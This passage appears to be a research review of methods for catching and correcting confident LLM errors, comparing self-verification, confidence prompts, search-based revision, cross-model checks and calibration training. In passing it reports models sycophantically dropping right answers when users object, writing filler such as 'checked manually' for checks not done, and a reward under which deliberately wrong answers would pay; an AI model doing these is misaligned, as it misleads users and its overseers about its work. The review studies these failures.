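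Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use a more lenient test of knowledge. They take a question that the model got wrong and ask it again in up to 30 other wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. None of the variants adds a hint. They then put the error into one of three groups:

- It is a *semantic illusion* if any variant produces the right answer.
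- It is *expressed uncertainty* if no variant produces the right answer, but the model says it is unsure at least once.
- It is a *confabulation* if the model is wrong every time and never says it is unsure.

The first name comes from a trick question that psychologists use. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

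Kim and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer given with confidence, so they count only semantic illusions and confabulations as hallucinations. They treat an answer as confident if the model does not express doubt in words. This category is broader than overconfident errors, which require high measured confidence. The two may often coincide in practice, since Kim and colleagues found that several families of models consistently gave high confidence scores to their wrong answers.

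In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, with ten rewordings, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. An error counted as a semantic illusion if just one variant produced the right answer, so the 62% doesn't mean that a second pass would correct most errors. For a typical semantic illusion, only about four of 30 rewordings (13%) produced the right answer for Llama and five (17%) for Gemma, so a single new attempt would usually fail. Some of the right answers may also have been lucky guesses, especially on questions with few plausible answers.

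Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods of detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving them only the original questions. Methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a substantial share of the confabulations, about 20%.

Part of this difference follows from the definitions. If no rewording or change of instructions produces the right answer, a prompt to reconsider is unlikely to do so. Kim and colleagues reply that the same gap appears for methods that do not reword anything, including some that act on the model's internal activity. This makes the distinction more useful for choosing a method, but the test still nearly guarantees that a prompt-based loop will fail on confabulations. The more informative result is that even most of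 the recoverable errors went uncorrected.

None of the 14 methods is an explain-then-revise loop. In the closest one, the model looks for contradictions between its own statements and revises the text to remove them. Kim and colleagues report results only for groups of methods, so this method's own score is unknown. It belongs to two groups. The first contains methods that compare the meaning of several outputs, and it did best on semantic illusions among the methods based on uncertainty. The second contains methods that use uncertainty to change answers, and it did slightly better on confabulations than methods that only score answers.

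Allowing the model to abstain had a much larger effect on confabulations. Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced the share of errors classed as confabulations from 36% to 4% and raised the share classed as expressed uncertainty from 2% to 32%. An error changed groups if the model expressed doubt in even one variant, so the model would not necessarily abstain every time. Still, the result suggests that the loop's final instruction, which allows "I don't know" as an answer, could lead the model to express doubt about many errors that the loop can't correct.

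### Which overconfident errors can the loop reach?

A second pass is most likely to correct errors that the model can find by checking its answer against explicit conditions. If a model confidently proposes a seating plan that breaks the rules, checking the plan against each rule in turn should reveal the conflict, and the model can then look for another plan.

A second group consists of errors on facts that the model knows but did not use. A second pass is much less certain to correct these. In the invented example about Australia's parliament, the loop succeeded only when the notes included the move to Canberra in 1927. The uncertainty-based methods that Kim and colleagues tested detected about 72% of semantic illusions and corrected 29.5% of the ones they detected. Semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors, so a loop that did as well would correct about 13 of every 100 wrong answers.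 For a model that is right 80% of the time, revision would then lower accuracy if it made more than about 3% of the right answers wrong.

If the model has never learned a fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, a second pass can reduce overconfidence only by lowering the model's confidence or getting it to abstain, because a new date would be another guess.

A user can get some idea of which kind of error is likely by asking the question in several wordings, each in a new conversation. If the answers differ, the model may be able to produce the right one, and a second pass could correct the error. If the answer stays the same, it may still be one of the persistent errors that Simhi and colleagues found, so a search is a better check than asking for another explanation.

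## Which changes to the prompt make revision more reliable?

Revision does less damage when the model checks its claims without seeing its first answer, or is told to keep that answer unless it finds a specific fault. Other changes, such as having the model argue for rival answers, make its confidence more informative. Most of these methods work by protecting right answers, removing doubtful details or lowering confidence. There is much less evidence that they correct overconfident errors.

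### Checking claims without seeing the draft

A model that explains a wrong answer with that answer in view may repeat the mistake, as happens in snowballing. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by replacing the explanation with factual questions. The model works in four steps:

1. It drafts an answer.
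2. It writes questions that test the facts in the draft.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in light of the answers.

In one example, the model's draft listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked separately where she was born, the model answered Chicago, then left her off the final list.

The versions of the method differ in what the prompt contains at the third step. In the *joint* version, the model writes the questions and answers together, with the draft in the prompt. The *two-step* version uses a new prompt containing only the questions, and the *factored* version gives each question its own prompt. For biographies, the researchers also added a step in which the model checked each answer for conflicts with the draft before rewriting.

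The table shows the average number of right and wrong items in a response. The lists came from 56 questions about people of a given profession born in a given city. The biography figures are estimates based on the average number of facts and the share of them that an automatic fact-checker supported.

| Version | Lists: right | Lists: wrong | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
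| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored, with comparison | not tested | not tested | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Over all 56 questions, the two-step version cut the wrong names from about 165 to 38. It also cut the right ones from 33 to 21, a loss of more than a third, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call relatively small. The comparison step was more selective, halving the wrong facts in biographies while removing only about one right fact in 20.

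Hiding the draft mattered most on a harder set of lists, such as Mexican animated horror films. Both versions removed about 60% of the wrong items, but the joint version also removed 45% of the right ones, compared with only 5% for the factored version. On 418 questions with several short answers each, the factored version also added right answers that the draft had missed, raising recall from 0.38 to 0.46.

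Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions. With factored checks on the harder lists, 22% of the remaining items were correct after open questions, compared with 19% after yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, so "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" is a better check than "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?"

These results are dated because they come from Llama 65B, an early model that was not trained to follow instructions. The researchers also did not compare the method with a plain request to revise or with a vote over several drafts, so extra computation may explain part of the gain. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* later tested Chain-of-Verification on GPT-5.2 and four open models. Chain-of-Verification's answers had a larger share of unsupported claims than a newer method's answers at the same level of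 detail, by an average of 16 percentage points on biographies and 21 on other long answers. This comparison does not show whether Chain-of-Verification still improves on the draft.

### Arguing for rival answers

The explain step normally covers only the answer the model chose. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Think Twice Before Trusting*, had the model justify every option instead. In a separate prompt for each option, they told the model that the option was the answer and asked for an explanation. They then gave the model all the explanations and asked for the most likely answers, with a probability for each. They repeated this last step with the explanations in different orders and averaged the results.

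In one example, the model was asked how to repair a torn shirt and chose to sew the fabric together, with 70% confidence. After it also justified turning the shirt inside out first, its confidence in the original answer fell to 30%. The method changes only the confidence, so it cannot introduce errors or correct them.

The table gives GPT-3.5's AUROC, averaged over six sets of questions about sentiment, inference and common sense.

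| Basis for the confidence rating | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No explanations | 0.71 |
| No explanations, combining several prompts | 0.79 |
| Ordinary chains of thought | 0.72 |
| An explanation of each option, in a fixed order | 0.74 |
| An explanation of each option, rated one at a time | 0.75 |
| Full method | 0.81 |

Ordinary reasoning barely improved on no explanations, so the gain did not come just from writing more. But much of the gain disappeared when the order was fixed. Combining several prompts without explanations reached 0.79, and arguing for each option added only about 2 points over that fairer baseline. With another model, GLM-4, the full method scored about the same on CommonsenseQA as the same rating prompt without explanations (0.725 and 0.723).

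The ratings were still useful for deciding when to abstain. When the researchers withheld the least confident half of GPT-3.5's answers, accuracy on the rest rose on all six sets, including from 95% to 100% on film reviews. The study used only models from 2024 or earlier and questions with fixed options. On an open question, the model would first have to list candidate answers and might leave out the right one.

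Despite its name, the antithesis in Candussio's dialectic pipeline does not have to refute the first answer, or thesis. It may agree with it, as the loop's explanation may. The pipeline's gains over chain of thought are therefore not evidence that arguing against an answer helps, and a user who wants an opposing case has to ask for one.

Candussio also compared the answer proposed at the antithesis stage with the final answer, because the antithesis may be wrong. Anyone who adds an opposing argument to the loop needs the same comparison, since a persuasive case against a right answer could raise the right-to-wrong rate.

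### Revising only when unsure

In *Confidence Matters*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) made revision conditional on the model's confidence. Their If-or-Else prompt included the instruction "If you are very confident about your answer, maintain your answer", and told the model to update the answer otherwise. If the answer changed, they then told the model that it had given two different answers and asked for the best one.

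They compared this with a prompt that told the model to find problems in its answer. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge, sports and a letter puzzle.

| Model | No revision | "Find problems" | If-or-Else | If-or-Else with final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9% | 64.4% | 68.1% | 69.8% |
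| GPT-4 | 85.1% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
| Mistral Medium | 74.8% | 57.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

If-or-Else did better mainly because it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. On GSM8K, 80.1% of the later GPT-3.5 model's first answers were right. The request to find problems corrected 21% of the wrong answers but made 9% of the right ones wrong. If-or-Else corrected slightly fewer, 18%, but made only 3% of the right ones wrong. Its net gain was about 11 problems out of 1,319, which could be due to chance. The researchers did not compare the method with a majority vote using the same number of calls.

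A smaller experiment shows why the condition helps and where it fails. The researchers divided 100 GSM8K problems into those that GPT-3.5 answered consistently over repeated runs and those on which its answers varied.

| Answers over repeated runs | Problems | First accuracy | After "find problems" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87 | 82.8% | 77.4% |
| Varied | 13 | 27.7% | 39.2% |

Revising only the second group would raise overall accuracy from 75.6% to 77.1%. But about 15 of the 24 wrong answers were in the first group, and a rule to revise only when unsure would leave them unchanged. If consistency measures confidence, these are the overconfident errors that the loop is supposed to reduce.

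If-or-Else has the same weakness. In one failed example, the model gave a wrong answer, stated that it was confident and kept the answer. The prompt can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. When asked about a house whose value had increased by 150%, a model first calculated the profit correctly, then expressed doubt and changed its answer.

### Making doubtful claims vaguer

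For long answers, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* went beyond a single revision prompt and developed a method that makes doubtful claims vaguer one at a time:

1. The model divides its answer into short claims and rates its confidence in each.
2. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and rates those too.
3. The procedure selects the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if none qualifies.
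4. The model combines the selected claims into a new answer.

To measure how much detail survives, the researchers define the information in a claim as

1 − log|*E*_c| / log|*E*|

where *E* is the set of all things of the relevant kind and *E*_c is the set for which the claim would be true. The public database Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28. Changing the first to the second keeps about 70% of the information.

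The table shows how many more unsupported claims the other methods produced than this one at the same level of detail, in percentage points averaged over the five models. Each method kept a different amount of detail, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Biographies | Other long answers |
|---|---|---|
| One request to remove or soften doubtful claims | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| The same request, two rounds | 20.2 | 17.7 |
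| The same request, four rounds | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 15.6 | 20.6 |

On the second set, the single request almost matched the longer method with GPT-5.2 and beat it by about 2 points with the small model gpt-oss-20b. Repeating the request gave much worse results relative to the longer method, so a user who revises this way has good reason to stop after one round.

Putting a confidence threshold in the revision prompt did not produce a meaningful trade-off between accuracy and detail. This is a problem for the loop's last prompt, which tells the model to abstain below 70% confidence. It may be better to collect the confidence ratings first and apply the threshold outside the model. A user who has a set of answers already checked for accuracy can also choose a threshold to meet a target error rate. In the experiments, the actual error rates were close to the targets.

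The method preserves correct claims better than deletion does, but it can still remove useful detail from one with a low rating. It also leaves overconfident errors in place. If the model rates a false birthday at 95%, the date passes the threshold unchanged.

### Asking for confidence without an answer

Producing an answer may itself make a model overconfident, so Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, separated confidence estimation from answering. In their method, Answer-Free Confidence Estimation, a model sees ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly. It then answers them in response to a separate prompt.

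The closest baseline has the model answer the same ten questions and then estimate its score. The table compares the ECE of the two methods. The expert figures are averages over physics, chemistry and biology.

| Model | Expert science: with answers | Expert science: without | College biology: with answers | College biology: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
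| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Separating the tasks helped on hard questions but made two models less well calibrated on college biology, where they got about 90% right. The researchers acknowledge that the method can cause underconfidence on easy questions. They also report that GPT-4o's average ECE fell by 63.8% against this baseline, but their table swaps the averages for GPT-4o and Claude, and the correct figure for GPT-4o is about 26%.

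On 100 questions from SimpleQA, GPT-4o got 36% right. It estimated 78% when it answered first and 25% when it did not, so it went from severe overconfidence to mild underconfidence. (The published ECE of 0.06 for the second estimate cannot be right, because ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, here 0.11.)

A single estimate for ten questions also cannot identify which answers are wrong, so a rating after each answer is better for finding errors. Answer-Free Confidence Estimation is more useful for deciding whether to rely on a model for a whole type of question. The evidence for it comes from models released in 2024.

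### Rating each step and checking the weakest

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, used current Gemini models to test a method similar to the loop. In the "Draft-First" version, the model solves the problem, lists two to four claims that must all be true for its answer to be right, and gives each a probability. It then rechecks the claim it rated least likely. The prompt allows a new answer only if the model finds a definite contradiction or calculation error.

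The model multiplies the claims' probabilities to get its final confidence. For instance, three claims at 0.80, 0.75 and 0.80 give 0.48. Bui notes that this product is exact only if the claims are independent. The prompt also limits the final confidence to 0.80 if any claim is below 0.85.

The table compares this prompt with an ordinary one on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The last column shows what the Brier score would be if the confidence in every answer equaled the model's final accuracy.

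| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 9.4% → 14.4% | 0.704 → 0.472 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% → 35.0% | 0.580 → 0.488 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.0% → 37.6% | 0.549 → 0.440 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 45.6% → 46.6% | 0.438 → 0.344 | 0.25 |

All four improvements in Brier score remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but only Flash-Lite's gain in accuracy remained significant. The models were still far too confident, since a constant rating would have scored better in every case. Multiplying probabilities also tends to lower confidence in both right and wrong answers, so the scores do not establish that the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

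The accuracy gains may come from something other than checking the weakest claim. The prompt also asked for a thorough derivation, and the method used 5% to 151% more tokens on short tasks. The comparison covers only final answers under two prompts, so we can't tell how often the check itself changed a right answer to a wrong one.

On 30 programming tasks, Gemini 4.0 Argon completed 16 with the ordinary prompt, 21 with a simple instruction to review its work and 22 with the full method. On 64 command-line tasks, the full method reduced the number it completed from 29 to 21, although this difference was not quite significant at the 5% level.

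### Recording confidence before a challenge

In Bui's main experiments, users object to the model's answer. The model privately records its claims, evidence and probabilities before it reads the objection. It then follows a rule to keep well-supported claims unless a check confirms a specific fault. This matters for the explain-then-revise loop because a bare "Are you sure?" often makes models abandon right answers, even though it contains no evidence.

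One experiment tested five Gemini models on 20 reports and calculations. Fifteen of these were right and received a mistaken complaint, and the other five were wrong and received a valid one.

| Method | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written after the complaint | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Record written before, without probabilities | 32 of 75 | 23 of 25 |
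| Record written before, with probabilities | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

Writing the record first preserved many more correct drafts and led to only one fewer correction. The third row does not show the effect of the probabilities alone, because that version also used a different revision rule.

A much simpler instruction, to stand firm unless the complaint offers new evidence, may achieve most of this. In a separate run of the same task, the models made 35 of 75 correct drafts wrong with the ordinary prompt, 4 with this instruction, and none with the full record. Bui tested four models on 476 exam questions, half with a valid hint and half with a mistaken one. The score was the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected. The full record scored only 0.2 to 3 points higher than the simple instruction.

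Protecting right answers sometimes meant correcting fewer wrong ones. On SycEval, a set of open-ended questions with objections, the same average fell for four of the five models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the share of right answers spoiled fell from 9.4% to 5.4%, but the share of wrong answers corrected also fell, from about 64% to 46% judging by the published figures. In another test, on code, automatically keeping every claim above a fixed confidence level stopped models from fixing real bugs because, as with If-or-Else, the firm rule also protected confident mistakes.

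Asking for evidence helped when the model could point to a real check, such as a software test. On exam questions without tools, the model often wrote filler such as "checked manually". Four of the five models were 0.7 to 4.4 points more accurate after a challenge when the record contained only claims and probabilities. In a loop without tools, the model can therefore rate each claim without describing a check.

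## What do outside evidence and training add?

Outside evidence gives a model something to check its first answer against when it explains that answer. In a direct test, such evidence improved revision more than explaining alone did. Other models can expose an error that one model repeats every time, unless they make the same error. Training can make a model's confidence more accurate, and in one comparison it improved calibration far more than prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty did.

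### Searching before explaining

CorrectBench included one method, Reflexion, that lost accuracy when it ran without outside feedback. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Ex*, built outside evidence into a sequence much like the loop. Their method starts from a finished answer:

1. The model breaks the answer into short questions, and a program sends each one to Google Search.
2. The model reads the results and explains each factual error in the answer.
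3. The model rewrites the answer using those explanations.

In one example, the first answer was that the United States had 94 operating nuclear reactors. A search result gave 93, the explanation noted the mismatch, and the revision changed the number.

The researchers tested the method on 157 long answers written by GPT-3.5, containing 4,886 short facts that people had marked as true or false. They counted a false fact as removed if the revision no longer stated it, and a true fact as kept if the revision still did. The table shows the results when they left out steps. About 65% of the facts were true, so leaving every answer unchanged would score about 65% in the "handled correctly" columns.

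| Steps before revising | GPT-3.5: false facts removed | GPT-3.5: all facts handled correctly | GPT-4: false facts removed | GPT-4: all facts handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 62.2% | 24.5% | 67.7% |
| Explanation | 28.7% | 65.4% | 26.7% | 70.9% |
| Search | 25.4% | 67.5% | 45.2% | 74.7% |
| Search and explanation | 52.2% | 71.5% | 50.2% | 74.9% |

The second row is closest to the basic loop. When GPT-3.5 explained its errors and revised its answers without a search, it did no better than if it had left them unchanged. GPT-4 did better, but it was revising another model's answers.

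When the models had search results, the explanation doubled the share of false facts that GPT-3.5 removed. For GPT-4, it raised that share by 5 percentage points and barely changed the overall score. If the percentages pool all the facts, the explanation led GPT-4 to remove about 85 more false facts and lose about 75 more true ones. Nearly all of GPT-4's benefit therefore came from the search.

Separate prompts for explaining and revising removed more errors than a single prompt for both, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 4 points for GPT-4. This gives some support for running the loop as separate requests.

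Errors counted as "removed" were not always corrected, since a revision could simply delete the false fact or deny it. For example, Chain-of-Verification changed an actor's wrong birth date into a statement that he was not born on that date. Kim and colleagues also did not get satisfactory results on short texts, where the evidence often distracted the model from the error. They did not measure confidence, so the results don't show how many of the remaining errors were overconfident.

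### How much correct content survives

Counting only corrections would miss the facts that GPT-4 lost. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, recommends counting corrections and new errors separately and checking whether the revision kept the supported content of the original answer.

The review gives the example of two editors, EFEC and RARR, that received the same drafts and the same retrieved evidence. On answers to questions from the Natural Questions dataset, EFEC raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points, compared with 8.0 for RARR. EFEC would therefore rank higher if support were the only measure, even though it preserved the full intent of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for RARR.

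For models that can abstain, Huang separates coverage, the share of questions answered, from the error rate among those answers. Multiplying the two gives the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, then after revision answers only 60 and gets 9 wrong. The error rate among its answers falls from 20% to 15%, and wrong answers fall from 20 to 9. Right answers also fall, from 80 to 51, but neither error figure measures that loss.

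Evidence can mislead. A passage that names the previous holder of an office supports a wrong answer about who holds it now, and several search results may all copy one article. In its explanation, the model should compare dates and sources as well as check whether the evidence matches its answer.

### Using the first answer to search

Re-Ex searches for facts in an existing answer. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) ask for a quick answer because even a wrong guess may lead the search close to the right information.

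The model, Qwen2.5-7B, first answers without reasoning. It then explains the answer as a set of short links, such as "Modrić – plays for – AC Milan" and "AC Milan – competes in – La Liga". A program uses each link as a search query. The second link is wrong, because AC Milan plays in Serie A, but searching for it can still find a passage about the club's league. The model then answers again, given the passages, the links and its first answer.

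The researchers used 500 questions from each of three sets that require combining several facts.

| Questions | Right at first | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 127 | 45 | 66 | 148 |
| HotpotQA | 71 | 22 | 55 | 104 |
| MuSiQue | 13 | 4 | 42 | 51 |

Average accuracy rose from 14.1% to 20.2%. The scores are low partly because answers had to match the reference exactly. An ordinary search using only the question reached 17.3%. When the final prompt left out the first answer and the links, accuracy was only 14.4%, so hiding the first answer, which helped in Chain-of-Verification, did not help here. Sengupta and Wang suggest that the model needs something to fall back on when the passages are inconclusive.

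The method raised accuracy because there were so few right answers to lose. Across the three sets, the second pass corrected 13% of the wrong answers and made 34% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, it would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 27%, though a stronger model would probably have different rates.

One remedy is to search only when the first answer has a low token probability. This avoided the search for about 200 questions per set. Average accuracy was 18.6%, lower than with the full method, although accuracy rose slightly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The method also needs a first guess with some content. When the model could not recall which 1940 film an actor had appeared in, it wrote placeholders in its links, retrieved the wrong passages and gave a wrong answer.

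### Comparing answers from several models

If a model gives the same wrong answer in ten samples, the samples show no sign of uncertainty. A separately trained model may give a different answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreement to flag questions that one model answers consistently but similar models answer differently.

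They score how close two answers are in meaning, then calculate:

- self-disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and those of the comparison models
- cross-model disagreement = total uncertainty − self-disagreement

Suppose a model always answers "Canberra". Its answers have a similarity of 1 to each other and an average similarity of 0.3 to the other models' answers, so its self-disagreement is 0 but its total uncertainty is 0.7.

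The main tests covered five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks. Even among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. With the same number of samples, total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on every task, by up to 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still not far above chance.

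The method works best when models give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong. It helped less on tasks with many acceptable answers, where answers can differ without being wrong. On TruthfulQA, after the 20% of answers ranked most uncertain were withheld, accuracy on the rest was 73% when the ranking used total uncertainty and 75% when it used self-disagreement.

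*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) presents FINCH-ZK, a system developed at Amazon that also corrects answers. It puts reworded versions of a question to several models, and a judge model compares each sentence of the original answer with their responses. Another model rewrites only the sentences that those responses contradict or fail to support. A final pass then uses some of the responses to improve the whole answer.

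The system was slightly better at finding flawed responses when it sampled from several models than when it sampled only from Claude 4 Sonnet, with F1 scores of 65.1 and 62.0. F1 combines the share of flawed responses that the system catches with the share of flagged responses that are actually flawed. On GPQA-diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA, correction raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 68.2% to 76.8%. An upgraded version of SelfCheckGPT, the method based on a model's own samples, reached 71.2% for Claude and 75.8% for Llama, so the other models contributed little to Llama's gain.

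Goel and colleagues report a much larger gain for Llama's full responses, from 42.9% to 90.9%, using a language model with access to reference explanations to score them. The 90.9% score is hard to reconcile with the 76.8% of responses that chose the right option. Either the scoring model accepted many responses with wrong answers, or the program that checked the options missed some right ones.

### When models share the error

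Two models that agree may both be wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

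If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, that share rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%, whereas halving each model's error rate and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The experiments with 15 open models showed the same pattern. When classifiers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Choosing a more accurate second model is therefore likely to help more than just choosing one from another developer.

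A contradiction can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Suppose a researcher asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. But if both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

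This problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or architecture.

A second reviewer can find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the samples. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. A lightweight reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model.

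Song also found little benefit from a fresh session alone. The same model had an F1 score of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original conversation, and the difference was not significant.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Standard reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, however confident it was. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that confidence matters. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

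*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, and one at 10% scores −0.01. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% confidence but only 0.19 at 10%, so the model can't do well by always sounding unsure.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, and that reward is *p*². Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

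Not every penalty for miscalibration has this property. Logarithmic loss, for example, would subtract −ln *q* for a right answer given with confidence *q* and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points by guessing honestly, but would score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with passages attached, after removing some of the relevant ones. They tested it on similar questions and six other sets. They ran both trained models with and without the written analysis of uncertainty to separate the effect of training from that of the prompt.

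| Version | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with analysis | 62.3% | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.39 |
| RLCR, without analysis | 61.7% | 0.09 | 56.5% | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

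On HotpotQA, asking the conventionally trained model to analyze its uncertainty lowered ECE by 0.03. Training with RLCR lowered it by 0.28 even without the analysis, with almost no loss of accuracy. The analysis still helped calibration for both models, but it roughly doubled the length of the reply.

Besides lowering confidence overall, RLCR made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones, which helps a reader identify overconfident errors. AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 (chance level) under the right-or-wrong reward. On the other sets, it was 0.68, compared with 0.50.

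The near-perfect ECE of 0.03 applies only to questions like those in training. On other question sets, the ECE was 0.21, which is still high, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the model's answers had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RLCR. The experiments used only one small model, and ordinary users cannot retrain a commercial chatbot.

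### Reflection inside reasoning models

Many current models question and revise their work before they answer. Training for reasoning teaches much of this behavior, but it doesn't guarantee that they will catch their errors. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) describes "flaw repetition", in which a model repeats the same faulty reasoning in different words. It also reports answers that did not match the reasoning before them.

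Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, traced individual claims through such reasoning. They wrote questions about the technical documents that define internet protocols, so that they could check every claim. Some of the questions contained false statements. The model consistently rejected the false statements in only 92 of 863 questions, or about 11%.

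When the model hallucinated on a sound question, its reasoning contained 9.3 reflections on average, compared with 4.4 when it answered correctly. The hallucinated reasoning was longer, which explains some of the difference, but it still had about 50% more reflections per token. In some cases, the model became more confident in a false claim after returning to it, without finding any new support. The comparison does not show that reflection caused the errors, because a model may also reflect more on questions it finds difficult.

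Reflection corrected some mistakes. In the hallucinated answers to sound questions, the model adopted 46% of its own false claims, corrected 42% and rejected 13%, but the false claims it adopted were enough to make the answers wrong.

More reasoning does not always increase hallucination. *PhantomBench* (2026) found higher hallucination rates in reasoning models than in others, but raising the reasoning level of GPT-OSS-20B from low to medium lowered its rate. The type of training may matter more. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports evidence that training on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. However, it notes that the effect of the full sequence is still debated.

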